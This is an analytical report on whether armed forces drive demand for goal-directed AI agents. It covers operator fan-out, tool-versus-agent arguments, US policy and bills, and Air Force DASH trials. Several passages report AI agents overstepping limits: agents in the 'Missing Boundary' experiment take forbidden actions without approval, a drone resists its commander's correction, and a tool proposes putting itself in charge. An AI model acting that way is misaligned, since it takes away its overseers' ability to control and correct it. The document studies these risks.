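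Fifty minutes is a minimum, because it leaves no time for the operator to rest or for decisions to take longer as the force grows. Olsen and Wood expected decisions to take longer, since the operator has to work out which robot needs attention and then recall what it was doing. If each decision takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the horizon becomes 75 minutes.

They tested the equation with people steering simulated robots through mazes in search of targets. The three types of robot had the same controls but handled obstacles differently.

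| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | Bounces off and tries to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | Plans a path using the obstacles within sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Planning more than tripled the number of robots a person could run in the denser maze, which supports the idea that scarce operators create demand for goal-directed machines. But the bouncing robot's rule, which involved no planning, doubled the number. With fewer obstacles, a person could run nine planning robots instead of about five, with no change to the robots' software. An armed force can therefore get some of the benefit from better rules and easier tasks.

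In a further test, Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots. Fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so one person could not keep even one robot busy. The faster robots reached obstacles sooner and needed help more often. Faster drones would likewise need more operators unless each drone could handle more problems on its own.

The calculation gives the length of the horizon but not how many choices the drones make within it. Drones that circle and wait could operate for 50 minutes while making almost none. An armed force could also keep the horizon at five minutes by hiring ten operators or by letting one instruction cover a formation of ten drones. Autonomy also does not always save staff. The consequences of autonomous systems listed in a Defense Science Board briefing include coordination problems that may require more people, and gaps between responsibility and authority.

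Operators must also be willing to leave a machine alone. A drone that can plan for an hour saves its operator little time if the operator checks it every five minutes. Olsen and Wood noticed that people often redirected robots early or gave them short-term goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a new model, which separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the wider the gap between the two durations, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. In the study, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

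### Whether agents beat tools

People who study AI risk have debated a more general version of this question since at least 2011, when Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. He described a tool as a system that works out which action would best achieve a result and shows the answer to its user, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent also carries out the action. This is close to the difference between a plan that a commander must approve (level 3) and an objective that a machine pursues by itself (level 4).

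Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs in two ways, one of them economic. As a machine improves, the person who approves its actions causes more of the delay and, eventually, more of the errors. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Human players at first improved the results by choosing between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and the players' role has since shrunk mostly to preparing openings. Gwern expects armed forces to follow the same path, and points to the US Air Force's difficulty in hiring and keeping enough drone pilots.

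Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system to learn. An image classifier is limited to the photographs it receives, whereas a system that can send a drone back for another look can collect more information when an image is unclear. By this argument, military planning software already blurs the boundary between tool and agent, since a program that only recommends strikes may still direct the sensors that inform its recommendations.

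Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool. An agent can always choose only to give advice, as a tool does, so it matches the tool where action is useless and beats it where action helps, provided it has enough data to learn which situation it is in. That condition is hard for an armed force to meet. Chess gives clear results after every game, but a commander cannot fight a war thousands of times to teach an agent when to hold back. The proof also leaves out the work of checking whether an agent will hold back. A purchaser who cannot tell may pay more for a machine that cannot act.

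Large language models count partly against the claim about intelligence, because they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text. But GPT-3 could imitate agents well despite learning only from text, and Gwern infers that a system intended as a tool might contain agent-like planning anyway. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, describes a related possibility. If someone asks a planning tool for the best use of all available resources, the tool itself is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to put it in charge. The user can still refuse, but that means rejecting the plan the tool rated best.

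The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He argues that many valuable tasks call for planning and an understanding of the wider situation. Agentic systems might also be the easiest kind to build with existing methods, or agency might emerge as a by-product of training systems for difficult work. He put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80 per cent, assuming it becomes feasible to build them.

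Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution by selection needs only variation, some continuity from one generation to the next, and differences in how far each variant spreads. Competition between companies and between armed forces would supply these conditions and so create a *selection pressure*. Such a pressure makes systems with a certain property, such as agency, more likely to be bought, kept or copied, whether or not anyone values the property itself.

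Even a small advantage can compound. Suppose half of an army's systems are persistent agents and half are cautious tools, and each year the number of agents grows by 20 per cent while the number of tools stays the same. After *n* years the agents' share is 1.2ⁿ/(1.2ⁿ + 1), which is 71 per cent after five years and 86 per cent after ten. If accidents instead lead the army to retire 10 per cent of the agents each year, their share falls to 37 per cent after five years. The outcome depends on whether commanders more often see the agents' advantage or their accidents, and in peacetime they may see few examples of either.

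Eric Drexler, an engineer who studied AI at Oxford, replied to the general case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, could together do whatever a single agent could. The supply route would then not need an agent with a week-long objective. One service would find a route and stop, another would forecast fuel use and stop, and others would criticise the results before a person chose between them. People could intervene at every handover.

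This reply is weaker in a military setting because it depends on someone being present at the handovers between services. Lost communications and scarce operators are reasons to remove people from those points. If a scheduling program instead calls each service in turn and repeats the cycle until the route is open, the whole system pursues an objective over many steps, even though no single part does. Drexler's design would still help, because each service would be easier to test and its authority could expire automatically. With it, armed forces can do complicated work without agents while people remain in contact, but not necessarily once contact is lost.

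Armed forces may also acquire agents through the commercial market. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies make their systems agentic because their users want it, and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven. If so, an army that buys a commercial model may get a goal-directed system without asking for one, and military demand would explain less of the trend towards agentic AI than it seems to.

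### Mission command

Armed forces already delegate objectives to people. Under *mission command*, a senior officer explains the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Armies value this because orders arrive late, communications fail and the officer on the spot can see things that headquarters cannot. Largely the same reasons favour letting machines pursue objectives over longer periods.

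John Herrman, a retired US Army colonel, gives a good example in *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). In 2023, planners had to get hundreds of Americans out of Sudan when Khartoum's only viable airport was blocked. An order to arrange flights would have been useless, but the purpose was clear, so a team found a bus to the coast and boats to Saudi Arabia. Herrman thinks agentic AI could have searched live transport data and offered such routes in seconds, though people would still have chosen between them. He co-founded a company that sells this kind of planning software.

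The Defense Science Board expects important gains from machines that infer a commander's intent and deal with unforeseen situations. Only people would be allowed to change the mission's parameters or the rules of engagement. The board also suggests giving human teammates a history of the machine's training so that they know what to expect from it, as they would from a colleague's rank and service record.

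A commander can learn less from a machine's training history than from an officer's service record, though. After years of shared training, a commander can fairly assume that a lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge knows without being told that shelling the village beside it is unacceptable, and the lieutenant will answer for it if it happens. A machine may lack that knowledge, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight. A hundred drones running the same software may also all make the same mistake, whereas officers tend to make different ones. Mission command explains why commanders would want machines that can pursue an intent, but it does not show that any machine can be trusted to do so.

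### How control can fail

Sahoo traces six failures of control to the abilities that make an agent useful, and proposes a safeguard for each.

| What the agent can do | How control may fail | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Follow orders in ordinary language | It reads an order differently from its author | Compare its readings with documented meanings before deployment |
| Replan over many steps | It accepts a correction but changes little | Measure how far corrections change its behaviour |
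| Build up its own picture of events | It holds to that picture against the operator's judgement | Make it report disagreement and defer to explicit overrides |
| Use a chain of tools | Small authorised steps add up to something irreversible | Set a limit on irreversible actions, then require fresh approval |
| Operate for long periods | The operator's picture of it becomes out of date | Schedule reports, and allow only reversible actions if one is missed |
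| Coordinate with other agents | One compromised agent provokes defensive reactions in the rest | Isolate the affected agents and regroup the others |

The framework measures absorbed corrections by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change. In Sahoo's invented scenario, the drone that moved 40 per cent of its sensor time away from a false target scores 0.4, below the 0.6 that the framework requires for a moderate correction. That drone had also gathered the most false evidence, which made it resist the commander's view and therefore the order. The commander resets the drone's beliefs about the target, and control recovers within minutes.

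Sahoo presents most of these failures as new to agents, which seems too strong. The Defense Science Board describes airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the landing path while the flight computer was aborting the landing. Conventional computers could therefore act against their pilots' intentions without understanding language. Agents add a much wider range of possible misunderstandings, and their plans are long enough for one misunderstanding to affect many decisions.

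The safeguards also use up the operator time that delegation was meant to save. In the scenario, eight drones report every 15 minutes. If an operator takes 30 seconds to check each report, that is four minutes of work in every 15. For 100 drones it would be 50 minutes, which needs at least four operators. Jamming is a worse problem, because a commander cannot correct a drone or reset its beliefs without a link. To keep a drone under control after it missed a report, the framework would limit it to reversible actions. That rules out a strike, which is much of the reason for sending it.

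### When an agent keeps its goal but loses its limits

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe more specifically how an agent can exceed its authority. In a controlled experiment, they gave AI agents simulated office and computing tasks, such as sorting email or repairing a database. They counted a loss of control whenever an agent took an unauthorised action that had a real effect inside the simulation. This includes actions much milder than the power-seeking that Uuk and colleagues looked for, such as cancelling a meeting without permission.

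The experiment varied three things independently. *Goal pressure* added urgency, such as an approaching deadline. *Constraint degradation* replaced the agent's full history with a summary that kept the task but left out what the agent must not do. *Unsafe opportunity* gave the agent a working tool for a forbidden action, although the agent could always finish the task in a permitted way. Each factor had two settings, which made eight conditions. The researchers ran each condition with five models on six kinds of task, five times each, for 1,200 runs in all.

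Averaged over the other conditions, goal pressure raised the rate of lost control by 3.2 percentage points, from 14.5 to 17.7 per cent. Weakened constraints raised it by 22.8 points and an unsafe opportunity by 32.2, but the combination had the largest effect.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits intact | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

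The figure for goal pressure is an average that includes runs in which no forbidden action was possible, so pressure could not affect them. Among runs with missing limits and an available forbidden action, pressure raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent, although it fell slightly for one of the five models. On this evidence, urgency contributes to agents exceeding their orders but is not the main reason they do so.

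Ying and colleagues then tested agents under pressure on ten new kinds of task, with a forbidden action available. The agents took that action in 62 per cent of runs when the summary left out their limits and in none when the limits were intact. In one task, an agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software. Its summary recorded the goal and the version to restore but not the need to wait for approval, and the agent went ahead without it. Shortening the history did not by itself cause the failures, since on four of the tasks the rate was zero when the summary kept the limits and 87 per cent when it dropped them.

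The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these rates do not show how often ordinary summaries lose them. The tasks were also civilian and involved no enemy. But the mechanism applies directly to long military missions, because an agent that works for a week accumulates more history than fits in its context and has to summarise it. An instruction such as "Keep the route open" is likely to survive every summary because each new step depends on it, but a summary may drop "Stay off the road past the hospital" because that restriction may not come up for days.

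The results partly support the instrument premise. An agent that breaks a rule missing from its instructions is not defying anyone, and the remedy is ordinary engineering, which is to store the limits separately and never summarise them. That may not be enough, since agents with intact limits still overstepped them in 9.3 per cent of the original runs that offered a forbidden action. The failure also differs from a jammed gun or a faulty sensor, because the agent keeps working competently towards the goal its commander gave it.

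### Predictability and obedience

Commanders want machines that do what they expect, and this works against the argument for agents. Herrman, who favours agentic systems, thinks the hardest problem is persuading leaders to act on the systems' output. The Defense Science Board treats trust as central to wider adoption, and asks for systems whose behaviour people can observe, predict, redirect and audit. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth.

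However, a machine can be predictable in its steps or in its results. If a bridge is down, a scripted fuel convoy will take predictable steps but may not arrive, while a good agent is less predictable in its steps but more likely to deliver the fuel. A commander who cares mostly about delivery may reasonably consider the agent more dependable. An enemy can also exploit a machine whose every step is predictable. The steps matter far more in a strike because they include whom the machine attacks, so the preference for predictability is likely to hold back agents in targeting much more than in logistics or surveillance.

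Obedience raises a similar problem. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle never exceeds its orders, but it is no use to a unit that has lost contact. Armed forces need a machine that keeps pursuing its objective despite enemy interference but abandons it as soon as its own commander orders it to. Interference and genuine orders can look alike during a mission, since jamming, false messages and real corrections all arrive as signals that would divert the machine from its goal. Making a drone easy to recall may therefore also make it easier for an enemy to recall. Secure communications, while they work, can distinguish a commander's orders from enemy interference.

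The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input. A drone without a link cannot obtain input, so it has to stop. If jamming ends too many missions this way, commanders can buy better radios, accept the failures or give the drone more to decide by setting wider limits before launch.

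## What armed forces ask for and what they forbid

A commander can set wider limits for a drone only if someone has bought a drone that can use them and the rules allow it. The fullest recent statement of what American forces want to buy is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. He orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and starts seven projects to lead the way.

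### What has to be fast

Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". Most of the speed he asks for is administrative, although the phrase resembles Allen and Husain's argument for hyperwar. Suppliers must be able to get their newest models to the department within 30 days of public release. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal. Each of the seven projects has six months to produce a first demonstration, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. The department could meet all these deadlines without removing people from decision loops.

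Hegseth tells the digital office to set "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for the seven projects. Deployment velocity is presumably how quickly software reaches its users. Operational cycle time could be the time a staff needs to revise a plan, or the time from sighting a target to striking it. Removing a human check would improve operational cycle time. If a strike takes 50 minutes and an officer's review takes five of them, dropping the review cuts the time by 10 per cent, but the metric does not count the mistakes the officer would have caught. The memorandum also calls for measures of "mission impact", which could count those mistakes if the office designs them to.

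Hegseth then asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. If Hegseth means this, he is accepting a risk that the instrument premise leaves out. But the memorandum does not define the word, and elsewhere it uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with one another, so he might only be impatient with offices that have not coordinated their plans.

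On either reading, Hegseth applies one comparison to every use of AI, although the expected harm from mistakes differs greatly between a program that sorts email and one that proposes targets. The memorandum contains no estimate of that harm for either kind of program.

The department's plan sets up something close to a selection pressure. Small teams will compete, and the digital office will measure how much people use each system and what it does for missions. The department will rely mainly on those measures to decide which systems get more money and which to retire. Officials will also review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. The plan has the variation, continuity and unequal spread that Hendrycks thinks selection needs. But it favours whatever people use, and officers may well use a program that summarises a report in ten seconds more often than an agent that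 works for a week. The measures would favour goal-directed systems only if those proved more useful or more popular.

### Agent Network

Two of the seven projects are explicitly about AI agents. Enterprise Agents is for office work. Agent Network is for "battle management and decision support", and its scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Those two descriptions of Agent Network imply different amounts of delegation. Decision support leaves the decision with a person. A *kill chain* is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, so executing one could include the strike. When the department launched the system in June, within Hegseth's six-month deadline, officials described only level 3, in which the system produces plans for a human to approve.

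Both descriptions could be accurate. Much of a kill chain is staff work, such as matching a target to an available aircraft, checking its fuel, finding a clear route and drafting the order. Agents could do all of this work and leave the decision to strike to an officer. If they did this for twenty targets over several hours, reassigning aircraft as some broke down and others became free, they would be pursuing an objective over many steps, with human approval only before each strike.

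Enterprise Agents may reach level 4 sooner, for reasons unrelated to speed in combat. A mistake in a travel claim costs little and can usually be reversed, so an office has less reason to approve each step.

### A command for cheap drones

Hegseth's other large initiative is about quantity. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". The mission includes building rapidly, but not deciding faster than an enemy.

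The *cost exchange* is what one side spends compared with what it makes the other side spend. If a defender fires a $1 million missile at a $20,000 drone, it spends fifty times as much as the attacker, even if the missile hits. Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger, heavily armoured French army.

Cheap drones create a demand for autonomy because operators remain expensive. At ten drones per operator, a force flying 10,000 at once needs 1,000 operators on duty, or 3,000 across three shifts. At a hundred drones per operator, it needs 100 on duty, or 300 across three shifts. Each drone can still be simple. A drone that flies for half an hour, looks for a vehicle in a small area and dives on it is making choices within one task, which is level 2, and a low price limits the sensors and computers it can carry. If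 using drones in large numbers creates a need for goal-directed software, that software is more likely to be needed in the system that assigns drones to tasks than in the drones themselves.

The project's leaders aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and want to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but Vincent reports that, according to the leaders' memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. Before Hegseth's announcement, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a combatant command for autonomous systems into its defence bill, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June.

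### What "human judgment" requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. An officer might exercise judgement by approving every shot, or by switching on a Phalanx after checking that no friendly aircraft are nearby. Because the phrase covers both, it can be applied to many kinds of weapon but gives little guidance on a new one.

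People also disagree about which weapons the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks the existing definitions need an update, and describes a policy gap that exists because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes the Phalanx, and it would include a drone that hunted for a week and revised its plan every hour. It excludes an agent that plans an entire campaign if a person selects the targets. Because the definition depends on who chooses the target, it doesn't capture how many steps the machine plans, which is what the claim about agentic AI depends on.

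The directive may soon change. Liang reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. It was already easier to change than a law, because the Pentagon wrote it and can amend it. Hegseth's January memorandum does not mention the directive, but he told the digital office to bring all existing AI policy into line with that memorandum. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by law, which might in principle include those in the directive.

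### The Senate provisions

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would turn the directive's limits into law. Liang says the Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill includes text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted its inclusion.

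The bill would make it the Pentagon's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Officials would have to verify a weapon before it entered development and again before units received it, and its operators would need a way to deactivate it. The exemptions are wide, and which military systems they cover matters for the argument about speed.

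| System | Treatment in the Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun defending against missiles, with an operator supervising | Exempt, as a defence against time-critical attacks |
| Unarmed agent that manages a supply route | Exempt, if it counts as a system that is not a weapon |
| Cyber agent that officials reasonably judge non-lethal | Exempt |
| Strike drone in contact with its operator | Must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for input |
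| Strike drone that nobody monitors continuously | Covered, unless it qualifies for a special exemption |

In the first row, the bill addresses cases where people are too slow by letting a supervised machine shoot at objects such as missiles, without giving it an objective to pursue. The bill also exempts the kinds of system most likely to plan over many steps, as the next two rows show. But it has separate rules for "artificial intelligence capabilities" that are not weapons. Those rules do not fit well with an exemption for systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how the bill treats a planning agent.

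Only the special exemption in the last row could allow a long horizon for lethal weapons. The Secretary of Defense would have to find the unmonitored weapon safer and more reliable than verified alternatives that people supervise continuously, then notify the congressional defence committees. If none of them objected within 30 days, the exemption would apply. Because the test is comparative, it is easier to pass when the supervised alternatives perform badly. For example, a drone that has to work through jamming might qualify on the ground that a supervised drone would lose its link and miss.

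Much of the bill relies on the instrument premise. It sorts weapons into two levels according to the danger to people if the system should "fail to act as designed". If an agent loses track of a restriction but still competently pursues its goal, it is hard to say whether it has failed to act as designed. Other clauses go beyond this premise. They would require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and operators to be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways, whatever the cause.

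The verification rules also fit poorly with Hegseth's timetable. Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A unit that installed a new model every month could use 36 models under one verification if officials judged each one similar enough. But a new version of a language model can behave quite differently from the last, even when the software around it stays the same. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work against adaptive enemies, but Liang notes that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

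The committee's version adds records of how a system selects targets, and a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It also prohibits using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Liang says the House version is less detailed. It requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves more of the content to the department.

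None of this was law by early December 2026. The House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but a procedural vote towards taking up the Senate's bill had failed by 50 votes to 46 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a year-end package that could carry the defence bill along with government funding. Thune said the defence bill had "come together" (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026), but negotiators had not yet published the package, and it was still unknown which of the AI provisions would survive.

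Congress has at least considered AI systems that might not fit rules written for tools. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Section 1535 of the previous year's defence act requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Under the bill's text, quoted in DefenseScoop (2025), the committee is to make policy on the adoption and risks of AI more advanced than any that exists, up to artificial general intelligence.

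### Models without a supplier's limits

Hegseth's memorandum also directs the department to use models free from supplier usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. It gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". It included an ultimatum that raised the possibility of using a Cold War law on defence production, which Grantham-Philips (2026) explains in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's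 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate provisions to the dispute.

The episode is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to decide how it uses a model. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of a weapon, since a buyer may reject a restriction on principle without intending to do what it forbids. If anything, the demand is for a more obedient tool, because a commander who gives a lawful order does not want a company's policy, or a refusal the company trained into the model, to get in the way.

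The standard "any lawful use" works best when people choose the uses, because a lawyer can review a specific plan, such as a strike on a particular bridge. An agent that pursues an objective for a week may face hundreds of choices that no lawyer has seen. It would then have to judge for itself what is lawful, or work within limits narrow enough that the question is unlikely to arise.

### Proposals for "agentic warfare"

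Some American writers argue for organising armed forces around AI agents. In *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer argue that military headquarters are still structured much as they were in Napoleon's time. They compare several ways to build a staff around AI agents and test each against possible Chinese campaigns, such as a blockade. They prefer an "adaptive" staff, in which officers and agents keep exchanging feedback as the situation changes.

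Armed forces want agents for survival as well as speed. A large headquarters produces a lot of radio traffic and is easy to find and hit. If agents take over routine staff work, the headquarters can be smaller and move more often, which would help even in a slow war.

Jensen and Strohmeyer also wrote *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025) with Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software to AI developers and the Pentagon. Scale has a direct commercial interest in agentic warfare because it leads Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI agents into military planning. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to give less weight to the title's suggestion that the race has already begun.

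*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more cautious. It accepts that AI can help commanders, but warns that a system may fail outside the conditions it was built for and that users may trust it too much. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument also applies here, because agents that produce more options require more human judgement. If a staff shrinks from 200 officers to 40 while its agents produce five times as many options, each officer has 25 times as many to assess. The officers must then either look at each option much less closely or let other agents assess them. The second choice would move the staff towards level 4 even if a commander still signed every order.

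The CSIS proposals keep people in charge of decisions, so they are mostly proposals for level 3. They are evidence of demand for systems that plan, but not evidence that armed forces want to stop approving the plans.

### China and Britain

The PLA expects a future of what it calls "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and logistics. It follows "informatized" warfare, which centred on networks and precision weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". The Communist Party's 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces, and of ways to counter them.

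These documents show that China wants more unmanned and intelligent systems, but they do not say that commanders should hand over objectives to those systems. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), based on dozens of Chinese-language articles, also found Chinese defence experts worried about technical obstacles to military AI. American writers who treat Chinese doctrine as proof that a rival will drop human review therefore go beyond the published texts.

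China's position on arms control leaves room for a great deal of autonomy. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, it listed five characteristics of autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last characteristic is closer to a concern about goal-directed systems than anything in the American directive's definition. But if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a manufacturer could avoid the category by adding a way to stop the weapon.

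In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that real-time supervision may sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, such as when a ship is under attack by hypersonic missiles and its defences might have to fire before anyone could react. American rules make the same exception for speed, for similar machines. Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) plans a "digital targeting web" for 2027 that would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons, so that a drone could strike a target found by a ship. This network would shorten the kill chain considerably even if humans made every decision.

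### Whether armed forces or companies are driving the change

Economists call a change *demand-pull* when buyers' needs cause a technology to be developed, and *supply-push* when the technology comes first and buyers find uses for it. The difference matters because military demand can be a pressure towards agentic AI only if agents would be rarer, or different, without it.

The timing suggests that commercial supply, more than military demand, drove the development of general-purpose software agents. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025, both for ordinary commercial users. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop "agentic AI workflows". Hegseth's memorandum came six months later. The Department of War describes the race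 as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", and proposes to draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment. The four contracts are worth at most $800 million combined, which is 0.4 per cent of $200 billion, a low reading of that figure. They are therefore unlikely to have decided what kind of AI these companies build.

The 30-day rule supports the same conclusion. The 30 days start when a company releases a model to the public, so commercial schedules determine what the armed forces receive and when. An armed force with its own requirements for agents would more naturally start with a military specification, such as the ability to work for three days without a radio link, and wait for a product that met it.

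There is older evidence that military demand drives the development of agents. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding CALO, a software assistant meant to learn its user's work and help organise it. Apple's Siri grew out of that research. Armed forces therefore wanted something like an agent, and helped pay for the groundwork, long before language models made one practical. NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025 is more ambiguous evidence. NATO said it took only six months from stating the requirement to buying the system, which is possible only when a product already exists. But Maven began as a Pentagon project in 2017, so earlier military demand had helped create the supply.

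Drones and other autonomous weapons are a different market. Civilians buy drones too, but they don't need one that can find a tank after losing its radio link. Armed forces create much of the demand for these weapons, and Autonomous Warfare Command would add to it. But the weapons mostly make choices within one task, which weakens the claim that military demand is a pressure towards agentic AI. That demand seems to matter most for the systems that plan least, and commercial supply for agents that plan over many steps.

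That division may not last. A force with thousands of drones needs software to coordinate them, and a commercial agent might be the cheapest starting point. Armed forces also change what they adopt. The contracts that remove suppliers' restrictions, and the preference for models that can be used for any lawful purpose, could produce military versions that differ from civilian ones, even though the same laboratory developed the underlying capacity to plan.

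Hegseth calls each of two tests a "primary procurement criterion": rapid delivery of the latest models and "model objectivity". Neither test mentions autonomy or the pursuit of goals. But if commercial laboratories keep extending how long their agents can work alone, the 30-day rule will still bring those agents into the department.

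## Trials of AI planners and pilots

The US Air Force has run a series of trials, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether AI can do the staff work of an air battle faster than people can. For each sprint, several companies and a team of military programmers meet in Las Vegas with *battle managers*, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In about two weeks they build software for one kind of decision and test it in a simulated war.

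### Three sprints in 2025

DASH 1, in April, covered decisions about what to do with something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. Crews worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews made decisions seven times faster with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as that of humans. These were initial results, and Henley writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff. The crews also had the tools only in the later scenario, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the two effects.

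Some of the tools were agents that started tasks without a prompt. But according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force wanted AI to draft plans and recommendations as a staff officer would, not to order the use of lethal force as a commander would.

DASH 2, held in July, focused on matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three *courses of action*, or plans for handling a problem, in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 320 seconds per plan for people and 0.8 for the software, so Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) called the AI 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, gave a much smaller figure in DefenseScoop's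 *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been timing different things, such as the software alone and a crew using it.

Their accounts of accuracy also differ. Claude said that some of the AI's plans were not completely viable because of subtle mistakes, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Both could be right if people's plans fail about as often. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund thought a single fix to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

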